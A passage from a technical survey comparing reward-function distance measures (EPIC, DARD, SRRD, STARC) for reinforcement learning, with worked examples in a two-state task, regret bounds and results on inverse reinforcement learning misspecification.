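With uniform state and action distributions, R pays 0.5 on average for a step from either state. Under W the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 from state 0 and (0 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.25 from state 1. EPIC's formula carries these averages into the canonical values of the possible transitions:

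| Transition | R | W | C(R) | C(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1→0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.71, so the EPIC distance between R and W is about 0.38, even though the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions. The distance between R and B is smaller, at 0.35, although B's unpenalised bonus makes an agent run back and forth and W does not change the agent's behaviour.

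Wulfe and colleagues, who developed DARD, produced the same effect in Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls. They took a shaped version of the ground-truth reward and replaced its values on impossible transitions with random noise. On data from random actions, its EPIC distance to the ground truth was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. They also trained a neural network on ordinary transitions, and its EPIC distance was 0.69. A similar network trained on shuffled transitions of the kind EPIC uses had an EPIC distance of only 0.014, which is good evidence that unfamiliar transitions caused the larger distance. The size of the effect may not be typical, because Wulfe and colleagues chose the networks' inputs to expose the problem. These inputs included squared distances between positions before and after a step, which become huge when balls jump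 across the scene.

### How DARD works

For a transition (s, a, s'), let S' be the next state that the transition model gives after a random action in s, and let S'' be the next state it gives after a random action in s'. DARD transforms the reward into

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')].

This looks like EPIC's formula, but the next states now come from the model instead of from anywhere in the data. Shaping with a potential Φ still cancels:

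| Term in C_T(R) | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| +γE[R(s', A, S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')] |
| −γE[R(S', A, S'')] | γE[Φ(S')] − γ²E[Φ(S'')] |

In the two-state task, DARD looks up rewards only for possible transitions. R and W are identical on these transitions, so the DARD distance between them is 0.

In most tasks, the last term still includes some transitions that the model does not allow. It pairs a state one step from s with a state one step from s', and the agent may have no way to get from the first to the second in one step. For example, if an agent in a corridor can step left, stay put or step right, and the evaluator is transforming the step from cell 5 to cell 6, then S' is cell 4, 5 or 6 and S'' is cell 5, 6 or 7. The last term therefore includes a jump from cell 4 to cell 7. No jump is longer than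 three cells, whereas EPIC would include jumps from one end of the corridor to the other. Using a real step from S' in the last term would avoid these jumps, but the step would end in states other than S'', so the potentials would not cancel.

Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to these small departures from the model, but concluded that the departures added some error in Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

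### Errors in the transition model

The evaluator needs a known or learned transition model. For Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues assumed that every ball keeps its velocity for one step, and for Reacher they used the simulator itself. They also trained neural networks to predict the next state. DARD needs predictions only one step ahead, so errors do not build up as they would over a whole simulated trajectory.

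Even with a poor model, DARD treats two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale as equivalent, because the cancellation in the table works for any S' and S''. For other pairs, a model that predicts impossible next states can make DARD find an irrelevant difference, as EPIC does with W. DARD can also miss a relevant difference if the model leaves out possible next states. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because its training data contained hardly any. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the coverage data include collisions.

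A milder case occurred in Reacher. On data from an expert policy, the distance between one learned reward and the ground truth was 0.184 with the simulator as the model, but only 0.143 with a learned model. The arm was usually close to its goal in these data, and the learned model overestimated the arm's small movements. Many predicted states therefore fell clearly outside the goal area, where the reward was easier to predict and the two rewards agreed more closely.

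### When nearby rewards are similar

DARD compares each reward with those of nearby transitions, so it works poorly when nearby rewards are almost equal. Suppose that a robot moves along a five-metre corridor in one-centimetre steps, forwards or backwards, and that its reward after each step is minus its distance in metres from the far end. For a reward that depends only on the state of arrival, the second and fourth terms of DARD's formula cancel. This leaves the difference between the reward and the average reward for a step from the same place, which is 0.01 or −0.01 here. EPIC subtracts the average for the whole corridor, which leaves values spread over a range of five. If a learned reward has random errors of about 0.02, they hardly affect EPIC but can be larger than the values that DARD compares.

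Wulfe and colleagues ran into this in Point Maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. They compared a learned reward with the ground truth, first with the original time step and then with one five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions had more distinct rewards:

| Time step | Coverage data | DARD | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random actions | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| Original | Expert | 0.480 | 0.034 |
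| Five times as long | Random actions | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Five times as long | Expert | 0.048 | 0.025 |

Point Maze also suits EPIC because its ground-truth reward ignores the next state and rewards learned from it tend to do the same, so impossible next states do little harm. For their main tests, Wulfe and colleagues added a bonus to Reacher for reaching the goal and lengthened the interval between states, because nearby rewards would otherwise have been too similar. Many robotics tasks combine short time steps with smooth rewards, so an evaluator should check for this before using DARD.

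The focus on nearby transitions has another consequence, which more accurate data would not fix. Suppose that arriving in any cell in the left half of a corridor gives a reward of 10, and arriving in any cell in the right half gives 0, except for one isolated cell that gives 6. An agent should stay in the left half. Under DARD's transformation, staying in the middle of the left half gives 10 − 10 = 0 per step, because the neighbouring cells give the same reward. Staying at the border with the right half gives 10 − 20/3, about 3.33, and staying on the isolated cell gives 6 − 2 = 4. If the discount factor is close to 1, the best policy for the transformed reward is to move to the isolated cell.

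EPIC's canonical form always has the same optimal policies as the original reward, and its regret bound relies on this. DARD's transformation lacks this property because its last term depends on s and s' together, so it is not in general a form of shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD was introduced without a regret bound and that applying the transformation a second time can change the result. They also prove that a large DARD distance need not mean high regret.

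### Why EPIC includes impossible transitions

Gleave and colleagues left the transition model out of EPIC because transitions that are impossible during training may become possible once the agent is in use. A comparison that covers these transitions can still be valid after the environment changes.

W shows why this might matter. Suppose a fault develops in the two-state task, so that "go to 0" fails half the time in state 1 and leaves the agent there. Each failure is one of the formerly impossible transitions, which W rewards with 4. The optimal policy for W is now to choose "go to 0" whenever the agent is in state 1. Starting from state 0, this policy has a return of 1.6 under R, compared with 2 for "always go to 1", so the fault has raised the regret from zero to 0.4. The evaluator would have seen a sign of this risk in EPIC's distance of 0.38, but not in a DARD distance computed with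 the original model.

Skalse and colleagues do not regard dependence on the environment as a serious limitation, because an evaluator who cares about a different environment can use that environment's transition model, and reinforcement learning requires the ability to sample transitions anyway. They make this argument about their own distances, but it also applies to DARD. It is less helpful when the evaluator does not know in advance which environment the agent will face.

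Even so, EPIC's warning is hard to interpret when the reward is a neural network. The network assigns a value to every impossible transition, but most of these values are meaningless and most of the transitions will stay impossible. Gleave and colleagues advise leaving them out of the coverage distribution, but they still enter the averages that produce the canonical rewards, as the example of W shows. For a learned reward in a physical environment that is unlikely to change, DARD's assumption seems safer, provided that nearby rewards differ enough.

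### Missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues consider an evaluator who has only a list of sampled transitions with their rewards. A reward model can produce a number for any transition, but this evaluator knows only the rewards on the list. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity. It can arise because the evaluator collected little data or because the task allows few moves. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

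Missing transitions prevent EPIC from removing all the shaping. In the two-state task with R and its shaped version R', suppose the data lacks the transition 1→0, and ignore actions to keep the arithmetic short. Under R', this transition has reward −2 and the transition 1→1 has reward 0, so the average reward for a step from state 1 should be −1. EPIC's sampling formula sums only the available rewards, which total 0, but still divides by two. The estimated average is therefore 0, and the formula removes the wrong amount of shaping. On the three remaining transitions, the distance between R and R' rises from 0 to 0.35. Dividing by the number of available rewards instead reduces the distance only to 0.15.

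More generally, suppose that the data contain a fraction u of the transitions EPIC needs from s' and a fraction v of those it needs from s. The shaping left in the canonical reward is then

γ(1 − u)Φ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s),

plus a multiple of the average potential and a constant. If both fractions are 0, the canonical reward keeps all of its original shaping.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with eight states and one action. The underlying reward was 1 for every transition, and they shaped it with random potentials between −20 and 20, using a discount factor of 0.5. They computed EPIC's canonical value for one transition, s₁→s₂, and repeated this 1,000 times with new potentials each time. With complete data, the value should always be 0.

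| Transitions missing | Standard deviation of the canonical value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| About 33% | 2.84 |
| About 77% | 7.36 |

If the potentials are uniformly distributed, the shaped reward for that transition has a standard deviation of about 12.9 before canonicalisation. More than half of that spread therefore remained after it when 77% of the transitions were missing. The values from DARD and SRRD varied less.

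### How SRRD works

SRRD takes its averages over the next states that actually appear in the data. Let S₁ be the states that follow s', and S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s. Let S₃ be all the states from which sampled transitions start, and S₄ the states that follow them. A first attempt at a canonical form would be

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

This combines DARD's local averages with an average over the whole sample, like EPIC's. But the four sets S₁ to S₄ can contain different states, so their potentials Φ do not cancel, and shaping still changes the result by the average of γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄).

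Nyanhongo and colleagues remove this remainder with four more terms, one starting from each set. Each new term cancels the potential of the states where it starts but introduces that of the states where it ends. They therefore make the terms end in matching pairs, using S₅ for the states that follow S₁, and S₆ for those that follow S₂:

| Extra term, averaged | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
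| +γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) |
| +γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) |

The four new terms cancel the remainder and one another's end states. Adding them to the first attempt gives SRRD's canonical form, which has eight terms. When the data contain a transition from every state to every other state under every action, EPIC, DARD and SRRD all reduce to the same formula.

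Six of the eight terms use only transitions that follow the task's dynamics, so the data are likely to contain most of those transitions. The other two terms, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, pair states that may be far apart. Both terms always include some transitions that can occur, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, but in a large task most of their pairs will be missing from the data.

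In the two-state example with 1→0 missing, EPIC gave a distance of 0.35 between R and R'. DARD's sampling formula gives 0.06, and SRRD's gives 0. SRRD was less accurate in a 15 × 15 grid, where Nyanhongo and colleagues compared pairs of shaped samples from a single learned reward. If the shaping comes from a potential, the correct distance is 0. SRRD gave about 0.58 even with every feasible transition in the data, and between 0.56 and 0.64 under various sampling policies. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70, but even a distance of 0.58 is too large to suggest that two rewards are equivalent.

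In larger sets of trials on a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped copy while varying the amount of data. SRRD's distance approached 0 with less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data always covered less than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison with no canonicalisation. SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing only by potential shaping. As the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the measures became about equally poor.

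Another option is to estimate the missing rewards by regression. In the same trials, this improved all three measures when the reward was a polynomial in the state and action features, but usually made them worse when the reward was sinusoidal or random, because the fitted model could not generalise from so few transitions.

### SRRD's error and regret bounds

Nyanhongo and colleagues also compare the three measures in theory, using two equivalent samples that contain the same transitions and differ only by potential shaping. They assume that the samples include nearly all transitions the task's dynamics allow. Their "relative shaping error" is the shaping left in the canonical reward, ignoring any constant, divided by the largest value that reward could have. This error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest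 absolute unshaped reward.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because SRRD gets the smallest bound by having the most terms in its formula. In the worst case, the proof rounds the leftover shaping up to 2M for all three measures, then divides by 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD, because their formulas still have two, three and six terms at that point. Without the rounding, the worst-case leftovers are (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. SRRD's advantage is real at the discount factor of 0.7 used in the grid trials, where the limits are 1.7M, 1.19M and 0.83M, but it nearly disappears when γ is close to 1. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not guarantee the same order in practice.

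They also derive a regret bound by adapting the proof for EPIC. Under the same coverage condition, the regret is at most

32K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where D is now the SRRD distance. The constant is twice EPIC's because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. The adaptation is possible because each of SRRD's averages depends on s or on s' but never on both, so the transformation can be a form of shaping. This requires S₃ and S₄ to have the same distribution. In a task with an end they often do not, since a final state is never the start of a transition and the agent may never return to its first state. The proof also assumes that the average reward over some of the transitions is never larger in size than the reward as a whole, which can fail when a few transitions carry most of the reward. And the bound applies to the exact distance, which requires the full reward function, and not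 to an estimate from sparse data.

### Computing cost

EPIC can reuse its average over the whole sample, but for each transition DARD needs a new average over pairs of states, and SRRD needs four. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues transformed 100,000 transitions with 64 possible actions at each step, which takes about 100,000 × 64² = 410 million look-ups for DARD's last term alone.

If the sets of next states are as large as the whole second batch, the number of look-ups is proportional to the size of the first batch times the square of the size of the second. With the 4,096 samples per batch that EPIC used in its 17-second run on PointMass, this is about 69 billion look-ups, which would take about 19 hours at the same speed, longer than training the policies took. An evaluator would normally use smaller batches, and with 100 samples in each, the total falls to about a million. The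 sets of next states are also usually much smaller than the batch.

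## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues introduced Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances between reward functions. A STARC distance is specific to one environment and, like DARD, uses its transition model. It is unaffected by any change to a reward that preserves the ranking of policies in that environment, while EPIC and DARD are unaffected only by shaping, scaling and constant shifts. It also bounds regret from above and below, so it is small exactly when regret is low.

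### Same optimal policies, different rankings

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently. In the two-state task, let F equal R except that going from state 1 to state 0 gives −4 instead of 0. "Always go to 1" is optimal under both. But an agent that starts in state 0 and alternates between the states has a return of 1.33 under R and −1.33 under F. "Always go to 0" has a return of 0 under both, so alternating ranks above it under R and below it under F.

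This difference matters only when training stops short of an optimal policy, as it often does. An agent trained on F might then stay in state 0 when alternating would be better under R.

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when each kind of agreement occurs. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if some function ψ of the state makes the average of R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S') equal to ψ(s) for every action that is optimal under R₁, and less than ψ(s) for every other action. For F, ψ is 2 in both states. Going to state 1 gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while staying in state 0 gives 1 and leaving state 1 gives −3. The condition would still hold if the penalty for leaving state 1 were a million, so rewards with the same optimal policies can be very different. The condition for ranking all policies alike is much stricter.

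### S'-redistribution

Suppose an action leads to state x with probability 0.75 and to state y with probability 0.25. A reward of 2 for reaching x and 6 for reaching y averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. A reward of 4 for x and 0 for y also averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. The agent chooses the action but not its outcome, so replacing one reward with the other does not change any policy's expected return.

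Skalse and Abate call a change to the reward function an S'-redistribution if it leaves the average reward for each state and action unchanged, where the average is over the random next state S'. Impossible transitions don't affect this average, so their rewards can change by any amount. The reward W differs from R only on impossible transitions, so it is an S'-redistribution of R.

They proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. The starting distribution makes no difference, as long as the agent can reach every state. The earlier theorem by Ng and colleagues allows only shaping and scaling because it covers changes that have to be safe in all environments, and S'-redistribution is safe only for particular transition probabilities. In the example, the two rewards would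 average 4 and 2 if x and y were equally likely.

### The three steps

An evaluator computes a STARC distance by canonicalising both rewards, normalising them and measuring how far apart they are.

The canonicalisation function must give two rewards the same form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and each reward may differ from its own canonical form only in those ways. The function must also be linear, although Skalse and colleagues think the theory could probably work without this condition. The evaluator then divides each canonical form by its size, which removes positive scaling. A canonical form that is zero everywhere stays as it is, so STARC distances, unlike EPIC distances, are defined even for rewards under which all policies are equally good. Finally, the evaluator measures the distance between the two results, using the L2 distance or any other measure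 within constant factors of it. Skalse and Abate use half the L2 distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

The most practical canonicalisation function is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The evaluator picks any policy π and uses it for all the rewards. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under π and the reward R. Then

VAL(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is the next state that the transition model gives after action a in state s. Reinforcement learning researchers know this quantity as the advantage of action a: how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

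Averaging over S' removes any S'-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S') by Φ(S'), so the changes cancel.

In the two-state task, let π choose actions at random. Under R each step earns 0.5 on average, so both states have a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Under R', which adds shaping with Φ(1) = 2, the values are 1 in state 0 and 1 − 2 = −1 in state 1. For the transition 0→1, VAL gives 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under R, and 2 − 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 under R'. Under F the values are 0 and −2. The full results are:

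| Transition | R | R' | F | VAL(R) | VAL(R') | VAL(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

R and R' have the same canonical form, so the distance between them is 0. VAL(R) has length 1 and VAL(F) has length 2.83. After each is divided by its length, half the L2 distance between them is 0.38.

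For R, R', B and F, VAL gives the same canonical forms as EPIC, because a random action in this task leads to either state with equal probability, as EPIC's sampling assumes. For W, EPIC gives a distance of 0.38 from R, while VAL gives 0 because it never uses the rewards of impossible transitions.

### Soundness and completeness

Write G₁(π) and G₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d **sound** if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all pairs of policies with G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁),

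G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max G₁ − min G₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the return lost under R₁ when an agent switches from π₁ to π₂, where the switch does not lower the return under R₂. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R₁. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that no such switch loses more than a small share of that difference.

A distance is **complete** if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards, some pair of policies with G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁) has

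G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max G₁ − min G₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

(The full definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if all policies are equally good under each of them.) A positive distance then always means that some loss is possible.

These definitions cover all pairs of policies, including pairs in which neither is optimal. Suppose an agent in the two-state task starts in state 0, always moves to state 1, and leaves state 1 half the time. Its return is 1.6 under R and 0 under F. "Always go to 0" has a return of 0 under both. F therefore gives no reason to avoid switching to "always go to 0", but the switch loses 1.6 of the 2 points available under R. The table compares this worst loss with the ordinary regret from training to the optimum, for an agent that starts in state 0:

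| Reward compared with R | Regret from its optimal policy | Worst loss from any switch | STARC distance with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R' (shaped) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W (impossible transitions changed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (penalty for leaving state 1) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| B (repeatable bonus) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| −R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

F is slightly further from R than B is, even though training to the optimum on F is harmless and training on B is not. This ordering could mislead an evaluator who is sure that training will reach the optimum. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

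Every STARC distance is provably both sound and complete, so the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

### Rewards as directions

The proofs have a geometric interpretation. For any policy, list how often the agent makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these visit frequencies multiplied by the rewards. In the two-state task, with a start in state 0, the frequencies are:

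| Policy | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always go to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point in four-dimensional space. The three points are the corners of a triangle, and every other policy corresponds to a point in that triangle. A reward defines the direction across the triangle in which the return rises fastest. Shaping and S'-redistribution only add components perpendicular to the triangle, so projecting the reward onto the triangle's plane removes them. Scaling changes the length of the projection but not its direction.

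After projection, R and R' point the same way, B is at 44° to R, F is at 48°, and −R points the opposite way. Half the L2 distance between the normalised projections is the sine of half the angle, which gives 0.37 for B, 0.41 for F and 1 for −R. VAL gives slightly different numbers because it does not project at a right angle.

When R₁ and R₂ have different directions, the evaluator can draw a line across the triangle along which the return under R₂ is constant. The return under R₁ changes along that line, and it changes faster the larger the angle is, up to 90°. The policies at the two ends are equally good under R₂ but not under R₁, so a positive distance implies some loss. When the angle is small, moving along such a line cannot cause a large loss, which is why STARC distances are sound. In larger tasks the triangle becomes a many-sided solid, but the argument is the same.

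Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two sound and complete distances for the same environment are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. They describe STARC as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards.

The theorems do not give the size of the constants, which can be extreme in some environments. Suppose an agent makes one choice in a main room, worth 1 or 0, and then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making another choice in a side room, also worth 1 or 0. Two rewards assign the same values in the main room but swap the values in the side room. With VAL and the L2 distance, they are 0.71 apart, the same as two unrelated rewards. Yet the worst loss is only about 0.002 of the available return, because the agent so rarely enters the side room. Completeness does not rule this out, since L can be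 as small as the environment requires. Two STARC distances can also differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to a reference, even though the distances are equivalent up to constant factors.

### The case against EPIC

EPIC's regret bound covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extended it to all pairs of policies and showed that it still holds in every environment. But the bound is proportional to the size of the reward, ‖R₁‖₂, and they argue that the loss should be measured against the range of available returns. A loss of 1 is minor if returns range from 0 to 100, but it is the largest possible loss if they range from 0 to 1. The SRRD bound of Nyanhongo and colleagues has the same weakness.

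Size and range can be very different, because S'-redistribution can make a reward larger without changing any policy's return. In the two-state task, R and −R are at EPIC distance 1. If 100 is added to both rewards on every impossible transition, they still rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance falls to 0.01 under uniform distributions over all eight combinations of state, action and next state. The bound still holds only because the size of the reward rises from 0.71 to 71, offsetting the smaller distance. Skalse and colleagues proved that a similar pair of rewards exists in every environment, so EPIC is not sound in any.

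An evaluator could avoid this failure by leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution. This brings the distance back to 1 but invalidates the proof of the regret bound. It also doesn't help if the extra reward depends on chance. Suppose each move fails a quarter of the time and leads to the other state. Adding 300 for each failure and subtracting 100 for each success leaves the average reward unchanged. The EPIC distance between R and −R with this addition is about 0.003, even on a coverage distribution that contains only possible transitions.

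The failure requires two rewards that share the same large random component. This would be unlikely for noise on impossible transitions, but it could easily happen in a card game, where the luck of the draw affects the score much more than good play does. Two rewards that both count the score would correlate strongly even if they disagreed about which moves are good.

EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that always rank policies the same way. Suppose one reward for the two-state task gives 1 for choosing "go to 0" in state 0 and staying there, 0.5 for making the same choice but ending up in state 1, and 0 otherwise. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Under either reward, a policy is better the more often it chooses "go to 0" in state 0, whatever the transition probabilities are, yet the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.40. Gleave and colleagues defend EPIC's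 lack of a lower bound on the grounds that any two rewards agree in some environments, but this defence does not cover a pair that agrees in all of them.

### The case against DARD

DARD uses the transition model but does not remove S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions are both 0 on all possible transitions. On impossible transitions, the first gives 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second does the reverse. All policies have a return of 0 under both functions, but with uniform distributions and a discount factor of 0.9, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

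This number depends on a coverage distribution that draws s and s' independently, so most of its transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD mainly on transitions from the environment. On those, both canonical forms in the cycle are zero everywhere and DARD gives no distance. The counterexample is therefore weak evidence against DARD as people use it. The underlying objection is still valid, because DARD's last term can include impossible transitions even when the coverage data do not, as in the corridor example.

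### Unknown environments

STARC assigns R and W a distance of 0 because it uses the environment's transition model, so that distance can be wrong once the environment changes. If "go to 0" starts to fail half the time in state 1, the STARC distance between R and W rises to 0.43. As with DARD, an evaluator will know to compute the new distance only if they expect this fault. The EPIC distance is positive whether or not they expect it.

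STARC can be adapted to work without a transition model by removing shaping but not S'-redistribution. EPIC is one such distance. Skalse and colleagues proved that all distances of this kind have a regret bound with a single constant for every environment, but the bound is again proportional to the reward's size. Standard STARC therefore limits the share of return at risk in one known environment, while these distances give a looser guarantee that covers all environments. STARC is the better choice for a factory robot with a good simulator. EPIC may be the better choice for a reward that has to work in places nobody has modelled, despite its false alarms.

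### The cost of estimating values

VAL needs the value of every state under each reward, while EPIC needs only reward look-ups. In a small task, the evaluator can find these values by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. For large tasks, Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network, although direct evaluation was meant to avoid the computation and uncertainty of training. Each update moves the network's estimate of V(s) towards R(s, a, s') + γV(s') on transitions generated by the policy π.

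Many reinforcement learning algorithms also estimate value functions while training a policy, so VAL brings back some of the work that EPIC avoids, including choosing a network, learning rate and number of training steps. Estimating the value function is still easier than training a policy, because π stays fixed and the agent doesn't have to discover good behaviour. The same trajectories can be used for all the rewards, and they can come from a policy already known to be safe, such as ordinary human driving, so no one has to deploy an agent trained on an untested reward.

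Errors in the estimated values are a more serious concern. If the estimate for each state is off by e(s), VAL adds the average of γe(S') − e(s) to the canonical form, which is the same as leaving some shaping in the reward. The errors usually differ between the two rewards, so they do not cancel and can make the estimated distance far too large, as happened when Skalse and colleagues tested VAL on Reacher. The average over next states can also be hard to obtain. A simulator can repeat the same action from the same state many times, but a log of real events usually contains each state-action pair only once.

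As a shortcut, Skalse and colleagues propose computing the values in a different environment designed to make this easy. This still removes shaping, but it can fail to remove S'-redistribution. For example, with values from the faulty version of the two-state task, state 0 is worth 1.14 under R and 1.57 under W. The two rewards then have different canonical forms in the original task, even though they rank all policies in that task the same way.

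### What STARC implies for inverse reinforcement learning

Skalse and colleagues say that one of their main reasons for developing STARC was to study inverse reinforcement learning mathematically. The computation needed to estimate values does not matter in a proof. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers an algorithm that makes a wrong assumption about how people act on their preferences. The algorithm finds a reward that would explain the observed behaviour if the assumption were true, and the paper measures the error as the STARC distance from this reward to the person's true reward.

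They study three common assumptions: that people act optimally, that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), and that they balance return against randomness (maximal causal entropy). The last two include a parameter for how random the behaviour is. An error in this parameter is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward. But if the algorithm's discount factor or transition model is even slightly wrong, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 under any of the three assumptions.

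The two-state task shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Let H be R plus shaping with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 200, for a discount factor of 0.5:

| Transition | R | H | H with the shaping for γ = 0.51 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 101 | −1 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −200 | 0 |
| 1→1 | 1 | −99 | −1 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, R and H rank all policies alike, so a person behaves the same way with either reward. At 0.51, H is equivalent to −R, and the STARC distance between R and H is 1. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.5 but the algorithm and the evaluator use 0.51. The person's behaviour is the same whether the true reward is R or H, so the algorithm learns the same reward in both cases. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 from at least one of R and H.

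A reward learned under correct assumptions can fail in the same way when someone uses it in another environment, even if they had unlimited data from the original one. Skalse and Abate proved that, for all three assumptions, any change in the transition model can put two rewards that explain the same behaviour at the maximum distance of 1. Any change in the discount factor can do the same, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

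Small errors in the observed behaviour cause another problem. Under Boltzmann rationality with the randomness parameter set to 1, a person with the reward 0.01R chooses "go to 1" about 50.25% of the time, and a person with −0.01R about 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is nearly identical, but the distance between the two rewards is 1.

These are worst cases, and they rely on unusual rewards. H contains values up to 200 times the largest value in R, and someone with the reward 0.01R barely has a preference. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might give better guarantees, although this must not rule out the true reward as well. They also note that STARC distances are strict and that a weaker measure might give more favourable results.

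*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion under narrower assumptions. It limits the size of the reward's parameters and assumes that the expert favours better actions without always choosing the best one, and that a reward close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour. The reward learned from such an expert works as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. If the algorithm is wrong only about how random the expert is, the expert's apparent loss of return grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches have very little effect. The result does not extend to experts who never vary their choices, because randomness in the expert's behaviour makes the reward identifiable.

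## How reward distances are validated

A distance between reward functions can give wrong answers, so researchers test it before recommending it. Some tests use pairs of rewards whose correct distance is known from theory, such as a reward and its shaped copy, which should be 0 apart. Predictive tests ask whether rewards closer to the ground truth produce policies with higher returns or lower regret. Stability tests change the coverage distribution and see whether the results change with it. A distance can also prove useful in another task, such as working out which agent a reward came from. No measure went through all four tests in the paper that introduced it:

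| Measure | Known answers | Return or regret | Different coverage | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DARD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| STARC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SRRD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Known answers

Gleave and colleagues compared five hand-written rewards in PointMass, the task in which an agent tries to reach the middle of a line. Two of the pairs were equivalent, each made up of a sparse reward and its shaped version. The table gives the distance for one of these pairs and the time each method took for all 25 comparisons:

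| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval | Distance between equivalent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 1 h 52 min | 0.006 | Below 0.001 |
| ERC | 23 min | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| NPEC | 8 h 16 min | 0.316 | 0.58 |
| Training policies instead | 4 h 6 min | – | – |

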